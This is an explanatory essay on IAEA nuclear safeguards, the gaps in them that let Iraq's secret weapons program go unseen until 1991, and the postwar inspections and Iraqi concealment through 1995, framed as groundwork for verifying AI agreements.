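# Detecting undeclared nuclear activity, from Iraq in 1991 to the Additional Protocol, and what it implies for AI agreements

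## What nuclear inspectors checked before 1991

Undeclared nuclear activity means nuclear material, facilities or work that a state was required to report to international inspectors but did not. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. They use accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Until 1991, they checked mostly what states declared. That year, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running an undeclared nuclear weapons program, and the IAEA's member states later gave inspectors new powers to look for undeclared activity. Inspectors who tried to verify an agreement on artificial intelligence by inspecting declared data centers would face a similar problem.

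### The two bomb materials

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium both begin as uranium ore. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the lighter isotope that is useful for a bomb. A mill turns the ore into a concentrate, a conversion plant purifies the concentrate and changes its chemical form, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium with a few percent uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent, and weapons designers generally want 90 percent or more. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when some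 of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

A civilian power industry can use all of these steps, so the existence of an enrichment plant or a reactor proves little about a state's intentions. It is more useful to monitor the nuclear material. The diplomats who wrote the inspection rules regarded getting the material as the main hurdle to getting a bomb (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). The material is also unusually easy to account for. The IAEA pointed out in a 1983 booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards that inspectors can accurately detect and measure most nuclear materials, but not conventional explosives, poison gas or bacteria. In the early years, nuclear material was also scarce, expensive and confined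 to a few countries.

### The treaty and its accounts

The first IAEA safeguards covered single reactors, other individual plants and particular shipments. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, extended safeguards to whole countries. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers agree to work toward disarmament. Those five are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China.

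Each non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements all follow one model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons or unknown purposes, and deterrence of such diversion through the risk of early detection.

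The main method is bookkeeping. A state divides its nuclear plants into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and reports the changes to the IAEA. From time to time the operator takes stock, and the inspectors make their own measurements and compare the result with the books:

*material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory*

Suppose a storage site begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. Its records should show 90. If only 88 are counted at the stocktaking, inspectors have to explain the two-kilogram difference, which may come from a measurement error, a loss or a diversion. Between stocktakings, inspectors rely on seals and on cameras that photograph storage areas at short intervals.

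How much missing material should count as an alarm? The IAEA answers with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot exclude the manufacture of a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. It answers "how soon?" with the time a prepared state would need, under the best conditions, to turn the material into metal bomb components. The figures in the 1983 booklet were these:

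| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Natural uranium, or uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | about a year |

About ten tonnes of natural uranium contain the 75 kilograms in the last row. The IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time, with a probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false-alarm rate below 5 percent.

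The IAEA acknowledged that it did not always meet these targets. A full stocktaking can force a plant to shut down for longer than the seven to ten days in the table, so the working goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium was two to three weeks, which inspectors pursued through partial inventories. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, measurement uncertainty reached about 1 percent of the material. For a plant that processed a tonne of plutonium a year, that would be about ten kilograms, more than enough for a bomb. No such plant was yet under safeguards, but at a few plants handling low-enriched uranium the IAEA had to set its goal as high as five significant quantities. The agency was also short of money, and in 1981 its inspectors delivered only about 54 percent of the inspection days agreed with states.

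Even so, the accounts seem to have worked. Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion of declared material under any agreement of this type.

### Correct and complete

Safeguards specialists call a state's declaration correct if everything in it is as the state describes, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should be there. An auditor who compares the salary on a tax return with payslips can confirm that the figure is correct, but won't learn about a second job that pays in cash. To find that job, the auditor has to look beyond what the return declares.

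The opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 cover both declared and undeclared material. Under paragraph 1, the state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control anywhere. ("Source material" is essentially natural or depleted uranium and thorium; "special fissionable material" is plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233.) Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to see that safeguards apply to all of it.

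Part II of the same document, which contains the working procedures, is much narrower. Paragraph 76(c) limits inspectors' access during routine inspections to the plant's records and "strategic points". The IAEA and the state agree on these points after examining the plant's design. Paragraph 116 defines them as the places that together provide all the information needed for safeguards under normal conditions. They are typically where material enters, leaves or is stored.

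Limiting routine inspections to strategic points made sense because inspectors who can measure everything that enters and leaves a process do not need to observe the process itself, so the operator's trade secrets stay safe. But this works only for material that passes a strategic point. Inspectors had no routine right to enter the building next door, let alone a site the state had never mentioned.

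States had negotiated this narrow scope. Fischer's 1997 history of the IAEA describes eight months of talks in 1970 and 1971 in which 48 states took part. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most Eastern European governments pressed for extensive access. The Western European states in Euratom, the European nuclear community, succeeded in limiting routine inspections to the strategic points. They and Japan had large nuclear industries to protect, and they had leverage because they had made clear that they would not ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspections would involve.

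The rules also require the frequency of routine inspections to be kept to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. For a reactor with more than a small amount of material, the limit works out at 50 inspector-days a year. A state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, although paragraph 84 lets the IAEA make some routine inspections unannounced.

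### Where the accounts began

Safeguards also do not apply to mining or ore processing. Under paragraph 34(c), the full procedures begin only when uranium reaches a composition and purity suitable for making fuel or for enrichment. Before that point, a state had to report little to the IAEA beyond exports and imports, and not even those if they were for non-nuclear purposes. Fischer attributes this to the uranium-exporting countries, which wanted their concentrates free of inspection. A state with its own ore could therefore stockpile concentrate without the IAEA having any record of it, and without breaking any rule.

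Paragraph 37 also lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt up to ten tonnes of natural uranium from safeguards, which is about one significant quantity by the IAEA's own count. States also did not have to report work that involved no nuclear material. A centrifuge program, which enriches uranium by separating its isotopes in fast-spinning rotors, normally starts with a long period of making rotors and testing them empty. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the workshops that do this work can be strong evidence of what a state intends, but the IAEA had no right to be told about them.

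Under paragraph 42, a state must provide design information for a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it, with the deadline set in a supplementary document agreed with each state. Until the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the rule in 1992, the standard wording in that document set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived. This was meant to give inspectors time to check the design and plan their work. But the state decided when the material would arrive, so it could choose a site, build the plant and install the equipment without telling the IAEA. It would break its agreement only if it failed to report the plant by the 180-day deadline. Before then, an undeclared, half-built enrichment plant was legal, even if an inspector or a satellite found it.

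Rosenthal and colleagues do not attribute all of this to carelessness. In 1970 the drafters needed a system that states could afford and would accept, and it made sense to concentrate on the material closest to being usable in a bomb. Some of those choices made less sense as enrichment and plutonium separation became cheaper and easier to obtain.

### The power to look elsewhere

The model agreement did allow inspectors to go beyond the strategic points. Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers that the information from the state, including information from routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Inspectors can then visit additional locations, and Fischer stresses that the agreements do not limit where these can be. Even the Euratom governments accepted this.

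The procedure in paragraph 77 discouraged its use. The IAEA must first consult the state and get its agreement for access to the extra location. If the state refuses, the matter can go to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that makes the IAEA's main decisions. The Board can declare the inspection essential and urgent and call on the state to admit the inspectors without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board may report to the United Nations Security Council that the IAEA cannot verify the absence of diversion.

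Requesting a special inspection at an undeclared site amounted to telling a government, in front of its peers, that its declaration might be false. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, officials came to see special inspections as confrontational, to be used only when the Director General could present a compelling case to the Board. Inspectors who saw only declared buildings would have struggled to build such a case. The IAEA never made a special inspection at an additional location before the Gulf War.

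### Who would find a hidden plant

The IAEA was open about the limits of its inspections. In a 1983 booklet, it said that inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities, that the IAEA could not run intelligence operations, and that no state would let foreign inspectors roam its territory. The booklet also listed a secret, unsafeguarded set of plants among the options open to a government that wanted a bomb.

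Checking only declared material seemed tolerable partly because those checks were expected to expose secret programs too. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA expected any undeclared program to have links to the declared one, so safeguards on declared material would catch it. That is plausible if a state feeds a hidden plant with fuel from a declared reactor, since the accounts would come up short. It fails if the state builds a separate chain from its own ore or undeclared imports, because the declared accounts would still balance.

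The other version relied on spies and satellites. The IAEA thought it "probable" that national intelligence services would notice another state building any significant unreported facility, and observed that the state that found it would be free to tell the Board. But Fischer writes that until 1991 governments were reluctant to give intelligence to any international organization, for fear of exposing their sources or revealing how much their satellites could see. The system therefore depended on a foreign government finding a hidden program and choosing to report it, and no agreement required it to do either. The same booklet described Iraq as abiding by its safeguards obligations, though by Fischer's account Iraq's clandestine program had apparently begun two years earlier.

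## How Iraq's weapons program went unseen until 1991

IAEA inspectors went to Iraq about twice a year, always to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, a few kilometers south of Baghdad. They checked two research reactors, a small laboratory that made fuel, and a storage building. According to Thorne (1992), *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, these areas made up little more than a quarter of the site.

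Iraq was running undeclared laboratories elsewhere on the same site, in buildings that no inspector had entered. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Iraqi scientists there separated plutonium, converted uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, built and ran enrichment machines, and worked on the neutron source that starts a bomb's chain reaction.

Iraq even made plutonium secretly in one of the reactors that inspectors visited. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraq made fuel from natural uranium, irradiated it in the Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 reactor and extracted 2.7 grams of plutonium. This was far less than the eight kilograms that count as a significant quantity, but the work violated Iraq's safeguards agreement.

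### The program and its sites

In 1976 Iraq bought a research reactor called Osirak from France. Israel bombed it in June 1981, convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq then turned mainly to enriching uranium, in secret. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the scientist who ran the enrichment effort, later told inspectors that the program could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack.

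Iraq's first choice was electromagnetic isotope separation. A separator turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. Uranium-235 is lighter than uranium-238 and curves slightly more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used this method to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and later declassified much of the method. It is slow, expensive and labor-intensive, but the Iraqis could read about it in the open literature, and its main equipment was not on international export control lists.

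In 1987 Iraq also began to develop gas centrifuges, and from 1988 it had extensive help from German experts. It tried three other enrichment methods, with little success.

The program's code name was Petrochemical Project 3. Dillon and Baute, who both led the team that the IAEA set up after the war to investigate the program, estimate in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that it cost more than three billion dollars. They describe four groups: one for gaseous diffusion and later centrifuges, one for electromagnetic separation and the uranium to feed it, one for engineering and purchasing, and one for the weapon. In 1988 Iraq formally decided to build nuclear weapons, and it planned to have the first in 1991.

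Most of the development work took place at Tuwaitha, but production needed larger plants, and Iraq put these elsewhere. By January 1991, when allied bombing stopped the work, the main sites had got this far:

| Site | Purpose | State in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Al Jesira, near Mosul | Converting uranium into feed for the electromagnetic plants | Operating |
| Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad | First electromagnetic enrichment plant | 8 of 90 planned separators installed; about 0.7 kg of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent |
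| Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad | Second electromagnetic enrichment plant, a copy of Tarmiya | Construction 80 to 90 percent complete; no separators |
| Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad | Centrifuge research and development | A single centrifuge tested successfully; a hall for 120 machines unfinished |
| Al Furat, about 30 km south of Baghdad | Centrifuge factory | Construction nearly complete; some machine tools not delivered |
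| Al Atheer | Development and production of the weapons | Under construction |

Albright thinks Iraq built two electromagnetic plants so that if an enemy found and destroyed one, the other might survive. A Yugoslav company built much of the first plant, Tarmiya, but Iraq used only its own builders at the second, Ash Sharqat, which made it harder to discover.

The program was large, but it was not close to producing enough material for a bomb. Even in its best month, Tarmiya produced about 5 percent of its designed output. All the electromagnetic machines had made about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) put the earliest date for a bomb made with Iraq's own enriched uranium at late 1992. Albright's estimate is 1995. So before the war, most of the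 evidence for the program consisted of buildings, machines and purchases, which safeguards barely covered.

### The gaps Iraq used

Tuwaitha is the clearest example of what inspectors could miss when their routine access was limited to the strategic points of declared facilities. In 1987 Iraq began running electromagnetic separators in the site's building 80. Inspectors came to Tuwaitha twice a year but had no routine right to enter that building, because Iraq had not declared it.

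Iraq's domestically produced uranium stayed out of the IAEA's accounts for a different reason. At Al Qaim, near the Syrian border, a fertilizer plant recovered uranium from phosphate ore. Rosenthal and colleagues report that it produced more than 100 tons of concentrate, which Iraq used to supply Al Jesira. About ten tonnes of natural uranium make up a significant quantity, so the plant's output was several times the amount that would have concerned the IAEA in a declared store. But the concentrate was not yet pure enough to fall under full safeguards, so the IAEA received no reports on how much the plant made or where the concentrate went.

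Accounts differ on how much other uranium Iraq concealed. Thorne writes that Iraq's July 1991 declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that the country had never reported, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared the concentrate from Niger and Portugal and had not misused it. They agree that Iraq had not reported the uranium it produced itself.

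Iraq also used the safeguards exemption for small amounts of material. According to Albright, it reprocessed an exempted spent fuel element and extracted another 2.26 grams of plutonium. The amount was again tiny, but the work gave Iraqi scientists practice in separating plutonium.

Much of the program's work involved no nuclear material. Iraqi workshops machined magnet poles and made ion sources for the separators. The centrifuge team made rotors, balanced them and spun them on test stands. This work was specialized enough to reveal the program, but Iraq had no duty to report any of it.

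The countries that sold Iraq the equipment did not tell the IAEA about the sales. Foreign suppliers provided designs and machinery for Al Jesira, high-voltage power supplies for the separators, and centrifuge parts. H+H Metalform, a German company already helping Iraq with missiles, became the main channel for centrifuge equipment and expertise. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exporters could assume that a member state would use such goods only in safeguarded plants, so reporting the sales seemed unnecessary. If exporters had reported them, inspectors could have asked Iraq where the equipment was.

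Under the 180-day rule, Iraq did not yet have a firm obligation to report Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, which were unfinished and had not received nuclear material. Al Jesira and Tarmiya were already using uranium, so Iraq was breaking the rules by hiding them.

The IAEA also made little use of information from outside its own inspections, and it did not systematically review public sources. The press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, although Thorne writes that no hard information was available. Some of the public evidence was quite specific. *Does Iraq have the bomb?*, an article in the Australian newspaper Green Left, describes the arrest of five people in March 1990 for trying to smuggle capacitors from California to an Iraqi state factory. Capacitors of this kind are used to detonate nuclear weapons. Baute (2004) writes in *Timeline Iraq* that there were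 "quite numerous open sources in the late 1980s".

### The plan to take the safeguarded fuel

All these gaps involved material and work that Iraq had not declared. In August 1990 Iraq also decided to divert the highly enriched uranium that inspectors were monitoring.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the international reaction was severe. Iraq's own enrichment plants were still years from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so its leaders ordered a crash program to extract the uranium from the fuel of its two research reactors. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, supervised the weapons program and gave his staff six months to build a nuclear device.

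By Albright's count, the fuel contained 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 175 fuel elements, with an average enrichment of about 84 percent:

| Condition of the fuel | Fuel elements | Uranium before use in a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 69 | 14.1 kg |
| Slightly irradiated | 38 | 11.9 kg |
| Highly irradiated | 68 | 13.5 kg |

This comes to about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 25 kilograms that count as a significant quantity. The fresh fuel, which was the easiest to process, held only about 11 kilograms.

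IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha only about every six months. If Iraq had removed the fuel just after a visit, it could have worked on it for most of the six months before Kamel's deadline until inspectors returned and could notice the fuel was missing. Albright does not suggest that Iraq chose the deadline for this reason.

In practice, Iraq would probably have needed longer. It planned to process one fuel element a day, so recovering the uranium would have taken almost six months. Inspectors who later studied the program thought Iraq might have finished a device by the end of 1991, or perhaps by the middle of the year. That would have left time for at least one more inspection, if Iraq had still let the inspectors in. The inspectors would then have found that fuel was missing, but the IAEA would have had only months, or less, to get governments to act.

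By mid-January 1991, Iraq was close to starting the extraction. It had installed the equipment in a building at Tuwaitha and cut the ends off one fresh fuel element. The bombing campaign, which began on January 17, destroyed the building before Iraq had extracted any of the uranium. After the war, the IAEA accounted for the fuel.

It is less clear whether the idea was new in 1990. The IAEA thought the evidence fitted a plan Iraq made only after the invasion. If Iraq had always meant to use the safeguarded fuel for a bomb in 1991, it would be expected to have started work much earlier on a missile that could carry one.

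Albright is more suspicious, partly because of an Iraqi planning document from 1987. It estimated that Tarmiya could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb by August 1991 if it started with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5 percent. Iraq had a safeguarded stock from Italy of almost exactly that size and enrichment. The document's author told inspectors that someone had given him the figures and that he did not know where the uranium would come from. Iraq never diverted the Italian stock, and it may have hoped to buy similar uranium elsewhere. But the match suggests that at least some Iraqi planners were thinking about safeguarded material three years before the invasion.

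### What foreign intelligence knew

The IAEA had expected national intelligence services to notice any significant hidden plant, and they did notice parts of Iraq's program. Before the war, at least one government suspected Tarmiya. Before leaving for Iraq in May 1991, the first inspection team was briefed on the site and told to look for evidence of centrifuge enrichment. Tarmiya was an enrichment plant, but it used electromagnetic separation.

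Governments seem to have focused on centrifuges because they could see Iraq buying the parts. In the year before the war, several governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for the centrifuge program. In 1989 the German company Interatom trained about 20 Iraqis in skills useful for building centrifuge plants, apparently without knowing what the training was for. It canceled a second series of courses in 1990 because the West German government had become suspicious.

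The electromagnetic program was harder for governments to notice. Its main equipment was not on export control lists, and Iraq buried Tarmiya's power lines to conceal how much electricity the plant used. Thorne also notes that some described the method as obsolete because the United States had abandoned it once another process was available. He considers this a mistake, because computers and particle accelerators had greatly improved the technology since the 1940s. Information about Iraq's program surfaced only after the first postwar inspection.

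Intelligence on the centrifuge program had large gaps too. Allied aircraft destroyed most of Tuwaitha but did not bomb Rashdiya, which suggests military planners did not know it was the program's main research center.

American analysts had a reasonable idea of what Iraq's crash program could achieve. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes a U.S. National Intelligence Estimate from the time, according to which Iraq could build a crude device in six months to a year if it had a supply of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors' later estimates were similar. Iraq's declared fuel was an obvious supply, so analysts could reach this judgment without finding a secret plant.

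Fear of discovery did affect some of Iraq's choices. After the 1981 bombing, Iraq considered building a reactor underground. A foreign company advised that intelligence agencies would probably detect it. Albright writes that this advice further discouraged the Iraqis, who also faced huge costs. They then designed an above-ground reactor but never built it.

Governments did not tell the IAEA what they knew, even in the year before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this may have been partly because the evidence did not identify suspect locations. An intercepted shipment of centrifuge parts can show that a program exists without showing inspectors where to go.

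### Weak rules or unused powers

Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the IAEA could have done better, but they mostly blame the rules. Baute similarly calls it a "mistake of the whole community" to have a verification system without measures to detect a state trying to deceive it. The Iraqi evidence strongly supports this view. Iraq did not have to report the concentrate from Al Qaim, its centrifuge workshops or its unfinished plants, and inspectors could not ordinarily demand information about them.

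But the IAEA also had powers it hardly used. It had the right to keep checking the design of declared plants after they opened, but rarely did. It could have studied press reports and other public information. In principle, inspectors could also have wiped surfaces at Tuwaitha for traces of nuclear work nearby, although the IAEA first used such samples in Iraq only after the war.

The most important power the IAEA left unused was the special inspection. Kelley (2023) argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in practice lost this right by not using it.

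Tarmiya is a useful test of whether a special inspection would have worked in Iraq, because a government already suspected the site. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up the lead even if it had received it a year earlier. The agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

The case for blaming the IAEA's failure to use its powers is stronger at Tuwaitha itself. Its inspectors saw the site's other buildings twice a year, so it did not need a foreign government to tell it they existed. It could have asked Iraq to explain them, taken samples where it was allowed to enter, and requested a special inspection if the answers were unsatisfactory. Iraq might have refused, but a refusal would have given the Board of Governors a reason to look more closely.

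Better reporting rules would have helped only partly with the distant sites, because Iraq hid Al Jesira and Tarmiya even though it was already required to declare them. The IAEA needed information from someone other than the Iraqi government to find plants like these.

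## Inspection and concealment in Iraq after the Gulf War

After the Gulf War, foreign governments began to tell the IAEA where to look, and the United Nations Security Council gave the agency inspection powers far beyond those in any treaty. IAEA inspectors still needed more than four years to learn most of what Iraq had done.

### The ceasefire terms

On April 3, 1991, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the material for them or the means of making either. It had 15 days to declare any of these it already had. It then had to hand its weapons-usable material to the IAEA and let inspectors destroy, remove or disable the rest. Iraq accepted on April 6.

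The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM also handled transport for the nuclear inspectors and could designate undeclared sites for them to visit.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, set up a three-person Action Team for Iraq. Demetrius Perricos, who directed its operations, describes its start in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series by PNNL, an American national laboratory. The team had to borrow its inspectors, mostly from the IAEA's safeguards department, and Perricos refused to move to an office nine floors up because he wanted to stay among them. UNSCOM had only three or four staff at the time, but it found an aircraft, and the first inspectors reached Iraq in mid-May.

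Baute, who later led the Action Team, told the same PNNL interviewers that these were "dream conditions for verification". Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq at any time without notice. They could question anyone, demand any document and use any technology they found useful. Baute thinks no state would grant such rights in an ordinary treaty. Iraq had lost a war, and the Council was acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose sanctions and authorize force. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, also judged in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that these powers were unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections.

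Iraq had a financial reason to cooperate too. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the oil embargo would end only when Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. The Council seems to have expected this to take a few months, since it gave the IAEA 45 days to plan the destruction of the nuclear program and another 45 to carry it out.

### The discoveries of 1991

In its first declaration, Iraq said it had nothing to declare. The IAEA knew this was false, because its inspectors had been checking highly enriched uranium at Tuwaitha for years, and it told Iraq to try again. Iraq submitted a second declaration on April 27. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of extracts from IAEA reports, Iraq listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, the uranium plant at Al Qaim and the nuclear material it had already reported before the war. It left out the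 enrichment plants, the weapons sites and a much larger stock of uranium that it had secretly bought or produced.

The first inspection mission began on May 15 at Tuwaitha, to establish a baseline for later visits. Bombing had wrecked much of the site, but the reactor fuel appeared to be intact. Inspectors also examined a suspected site elsewhere but found no positive evidence of what had gone on there, according to Thorne's account in the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq had used the weeks since the war to clean up. It had stripped most of the electromagnetic separation equipment from its plants, buried it, dug it up again and driven it from site to site in convoys.

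The separators' magnets were huge, so they were hard to hide. In June, governments gave the IAEA information from overhead images that pointed to an army barracks, and the second mission went to look. Iraqi personnel repeatedly refused to let the inspectors into the military camps where the equipment was. While guards kept the team waiting at a front gate, a convoy tried to slip out the back. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and the Iraqis fired warning shots. A photo in the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* shows inspectors on top of a storage tank, looking for trucks that had carried equipment.

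After this confrontation, Blix and other senior officials flew to Baghdad, and Iraq promised full and free access. On July 7 Iraq issued a third declaration. It now admitted to working on four ways of enriching uranium and to recovering plutonium from reactor fuel, but described the whole program as peaceful. Inspectors confirmed the plutonium work, which was one reason the Security Council passed Resolution 707 on August 15. The resolution demanded a "full, final and complete" declaration and banned all nuclear activity in Iraq except the use of radioisotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

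Until September, inspectors had found a secret enrichment program but no proof of what it was for. That month, after governments told the IAEA about several buildings in central Baghdad, the sixth mission searched them without notice. In one, inspectors opened metal trunks full of technical reports, and a first reading left no doubt that Iraq had been developing nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials then took the papers by force and kept them for about six hours. Iraq later said it had used this time to catalog the reports and remove those produced by the group that worked on the weapon itself.

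Iraq did not get all the papers. Some inspectors had hidden papers on their bodies, including a progress report on the Al Atheer plant for the first half of 1990. The report identified Al Atheer as the place where Iraq would develop and produce the weapon, and inspectors learned the program's code name from it. The papers Iraq returned were also valuable. Dillon and Baute write that the cache contained about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports the program produced.

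The next day the team searched the program's headquarters and found many documents about secret purchases. This time the inspectors refused to surrender them. Iraq would not let the team leave with the documents, so the inspectors spent four days in the car park. Iraq gave in after the Security Council demanded, according to a chronology by the Washington Institute, that it let the team go at once, "without any conditions" and with all the documents.

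Even then, Iraq conceded as little as it could. In October it admitted to some weapons research at Tuwaitha and acknowledged that it had built Al Atheer partly for weapons work. But it insisted that the work there was only meant to establish what a weapon would require, in case the leadership decided to build one. The Action Team later learned that Iraqi officials had studied whether they could pass Al Atheer off as a materials research center, and had produced a brochure to support that story.

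The tips and the inspections depended on each other in 1991. Inspectors had the right to enter any building in Iraq, but they would probably not have chosen that barracks or those offices without the images and addresses that governments gave them. Governments needed inspectors on site because an image of a barracks could not show what was in the crates. Iraq generally admitted to an activity only after inspectors had exposed it.

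### Destruction without records

Over the next two and a half years, the Action Team dismantled what it had found. It blew up more than 50,000 square meters of buildings and destroyed or disabled about 600 tons of special alloys. The last of the reactor fuel left for Russia in February 1994. Kelley recalls that removing the fuel was difficult because environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste.

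In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed some of its equipment and documents, although Resolution 687 required international supervision. Baute calls this Iraq's most damaging act of concealment. In a 1997 letter to the Security Council, which UNSCOM quotes, Iraq said that "no written and no visual records were kept" because it had not foreseen that it "needed to prove the destruction to anybody". UNSCOM did not think Iraq had destroyed everything it claimed. Some missile tooling that was supposed to be scrapped had been hidden.

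The trouble with secret destruction is easiest to see as a sum:

*what Iraq may still have = what it acquired − what inspectors saw destroyed − what it destroyed in secret*

If inspectors cannot check how many machines a state destroyed, they cannot be sure that none remain. A state that destroyed 80 machines and hid 20 can give the same account as one that destroyed all 100. Nuclear material was easier to check because inspectors could collect it, weigh it and compare the amount with purchase and production records. Iraq declared 539 tons of uranium, in addition to its reactor fuel, and says that the IAEA eventually confirmed the figure.

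The Action Team had to dig for equipment, and its October 1997 report to the Security Council, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1997), covers excavations at 11 sites. At two sites south of Lake Tharthar, inspectors used underground detection equipment to find buried parts from the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion programs. The number and type of parts seemed to match Iraq's declaration, and Iraq had indeed destroyed most of them. But many expensive corrosion-resistant valves, which Iraq had bought for possible use in centrifuge plants, were in almost new condition.

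The results at other sites were less reassuring. At Tuwaitha, inspectors dug up much less equipment than Iraq had said it buried there, and Iraq had to search the surrounding area for the rest. At a liquid nitrogen plant, inspectors found a few parts of electromagnetic separators that Iraq had not declared. These findings showed that Iraq's account was unreliable in its details, even where it was roughly right, though they did not amount to a hidden program.

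### Hussein Kamel's defection

By 1995 the Action Team had most of the program's technical reports. But it still did not know how far Iraq had got in designing the weapon, and it had contradictory evidence about where the centrifuge work had taken place.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the whole program, fled to Jordan. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz urgently invited the IAEA and UNSCOM to Baghdad before the Iraqi government knew what Kamel would reveal. Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden information without the leadership's knowledge and had threatened the scientists to keep them quiet. The IAEA found this hard to believe but did not challenge it, because it wanted Iraq to keep providing information.

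Iraq now admitted that it had set out to build a nuclear arsenal. It also revealed its 1990 crash plan to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, and confirmed that the centrifuge center had been at Rashdiya. At the end of the visit, Iraqi officials produced a cache of documents that Kamel had supposedly hidden on his chicken farm, a discovery Dillon and Baute describe as rather theatrical. By Albright's figures, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages in all, along with 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 centrifuges. The most important item was an optical disc that appeared to contain all the program's technical reports on the weapon.

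Kamel added little about the nuclear program when inspectors met him in Jordan. Iraq had already disclosed the information because it feared what he might say.

UNSCOM thought that Iraq had badly misled it during four years of inspections. In a report circulated to the Security Council with Türk and van Walsum's *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM admitted that it had to revise its earlier favorable conclusions, which it had generally reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

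The nuclear inspectors had done better. Baute argues that they had uncovered the broad extent of the program well before 1995. They had also destroyed its main buildings by then, including Al Atheer, which they demolished in 1992 while Iraq was still denying the site's true purpose. Nothing Iraq revealed in 1995 showed that it still had a working enrichment plant.

The Action Team's inspectors spent four years in Iraq with the right to enter any building, but did not establish that the main centrifuge laboratory had been on the edge of Baghdad. That right was less useful because they did not know where to go, and they lacked full access to the people who could have told them. Until August 1995, Baute writes, Iraq tended to offer a single spokesperson for each technical area. Afterward, inspectors could talk to all the relevant scientists.

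Iraq's written declaration also improved. The IAEA rejected the existing 74-page "full, final and complete" version, and over the next two years Iraq expanded it to more than 2,000 pages.

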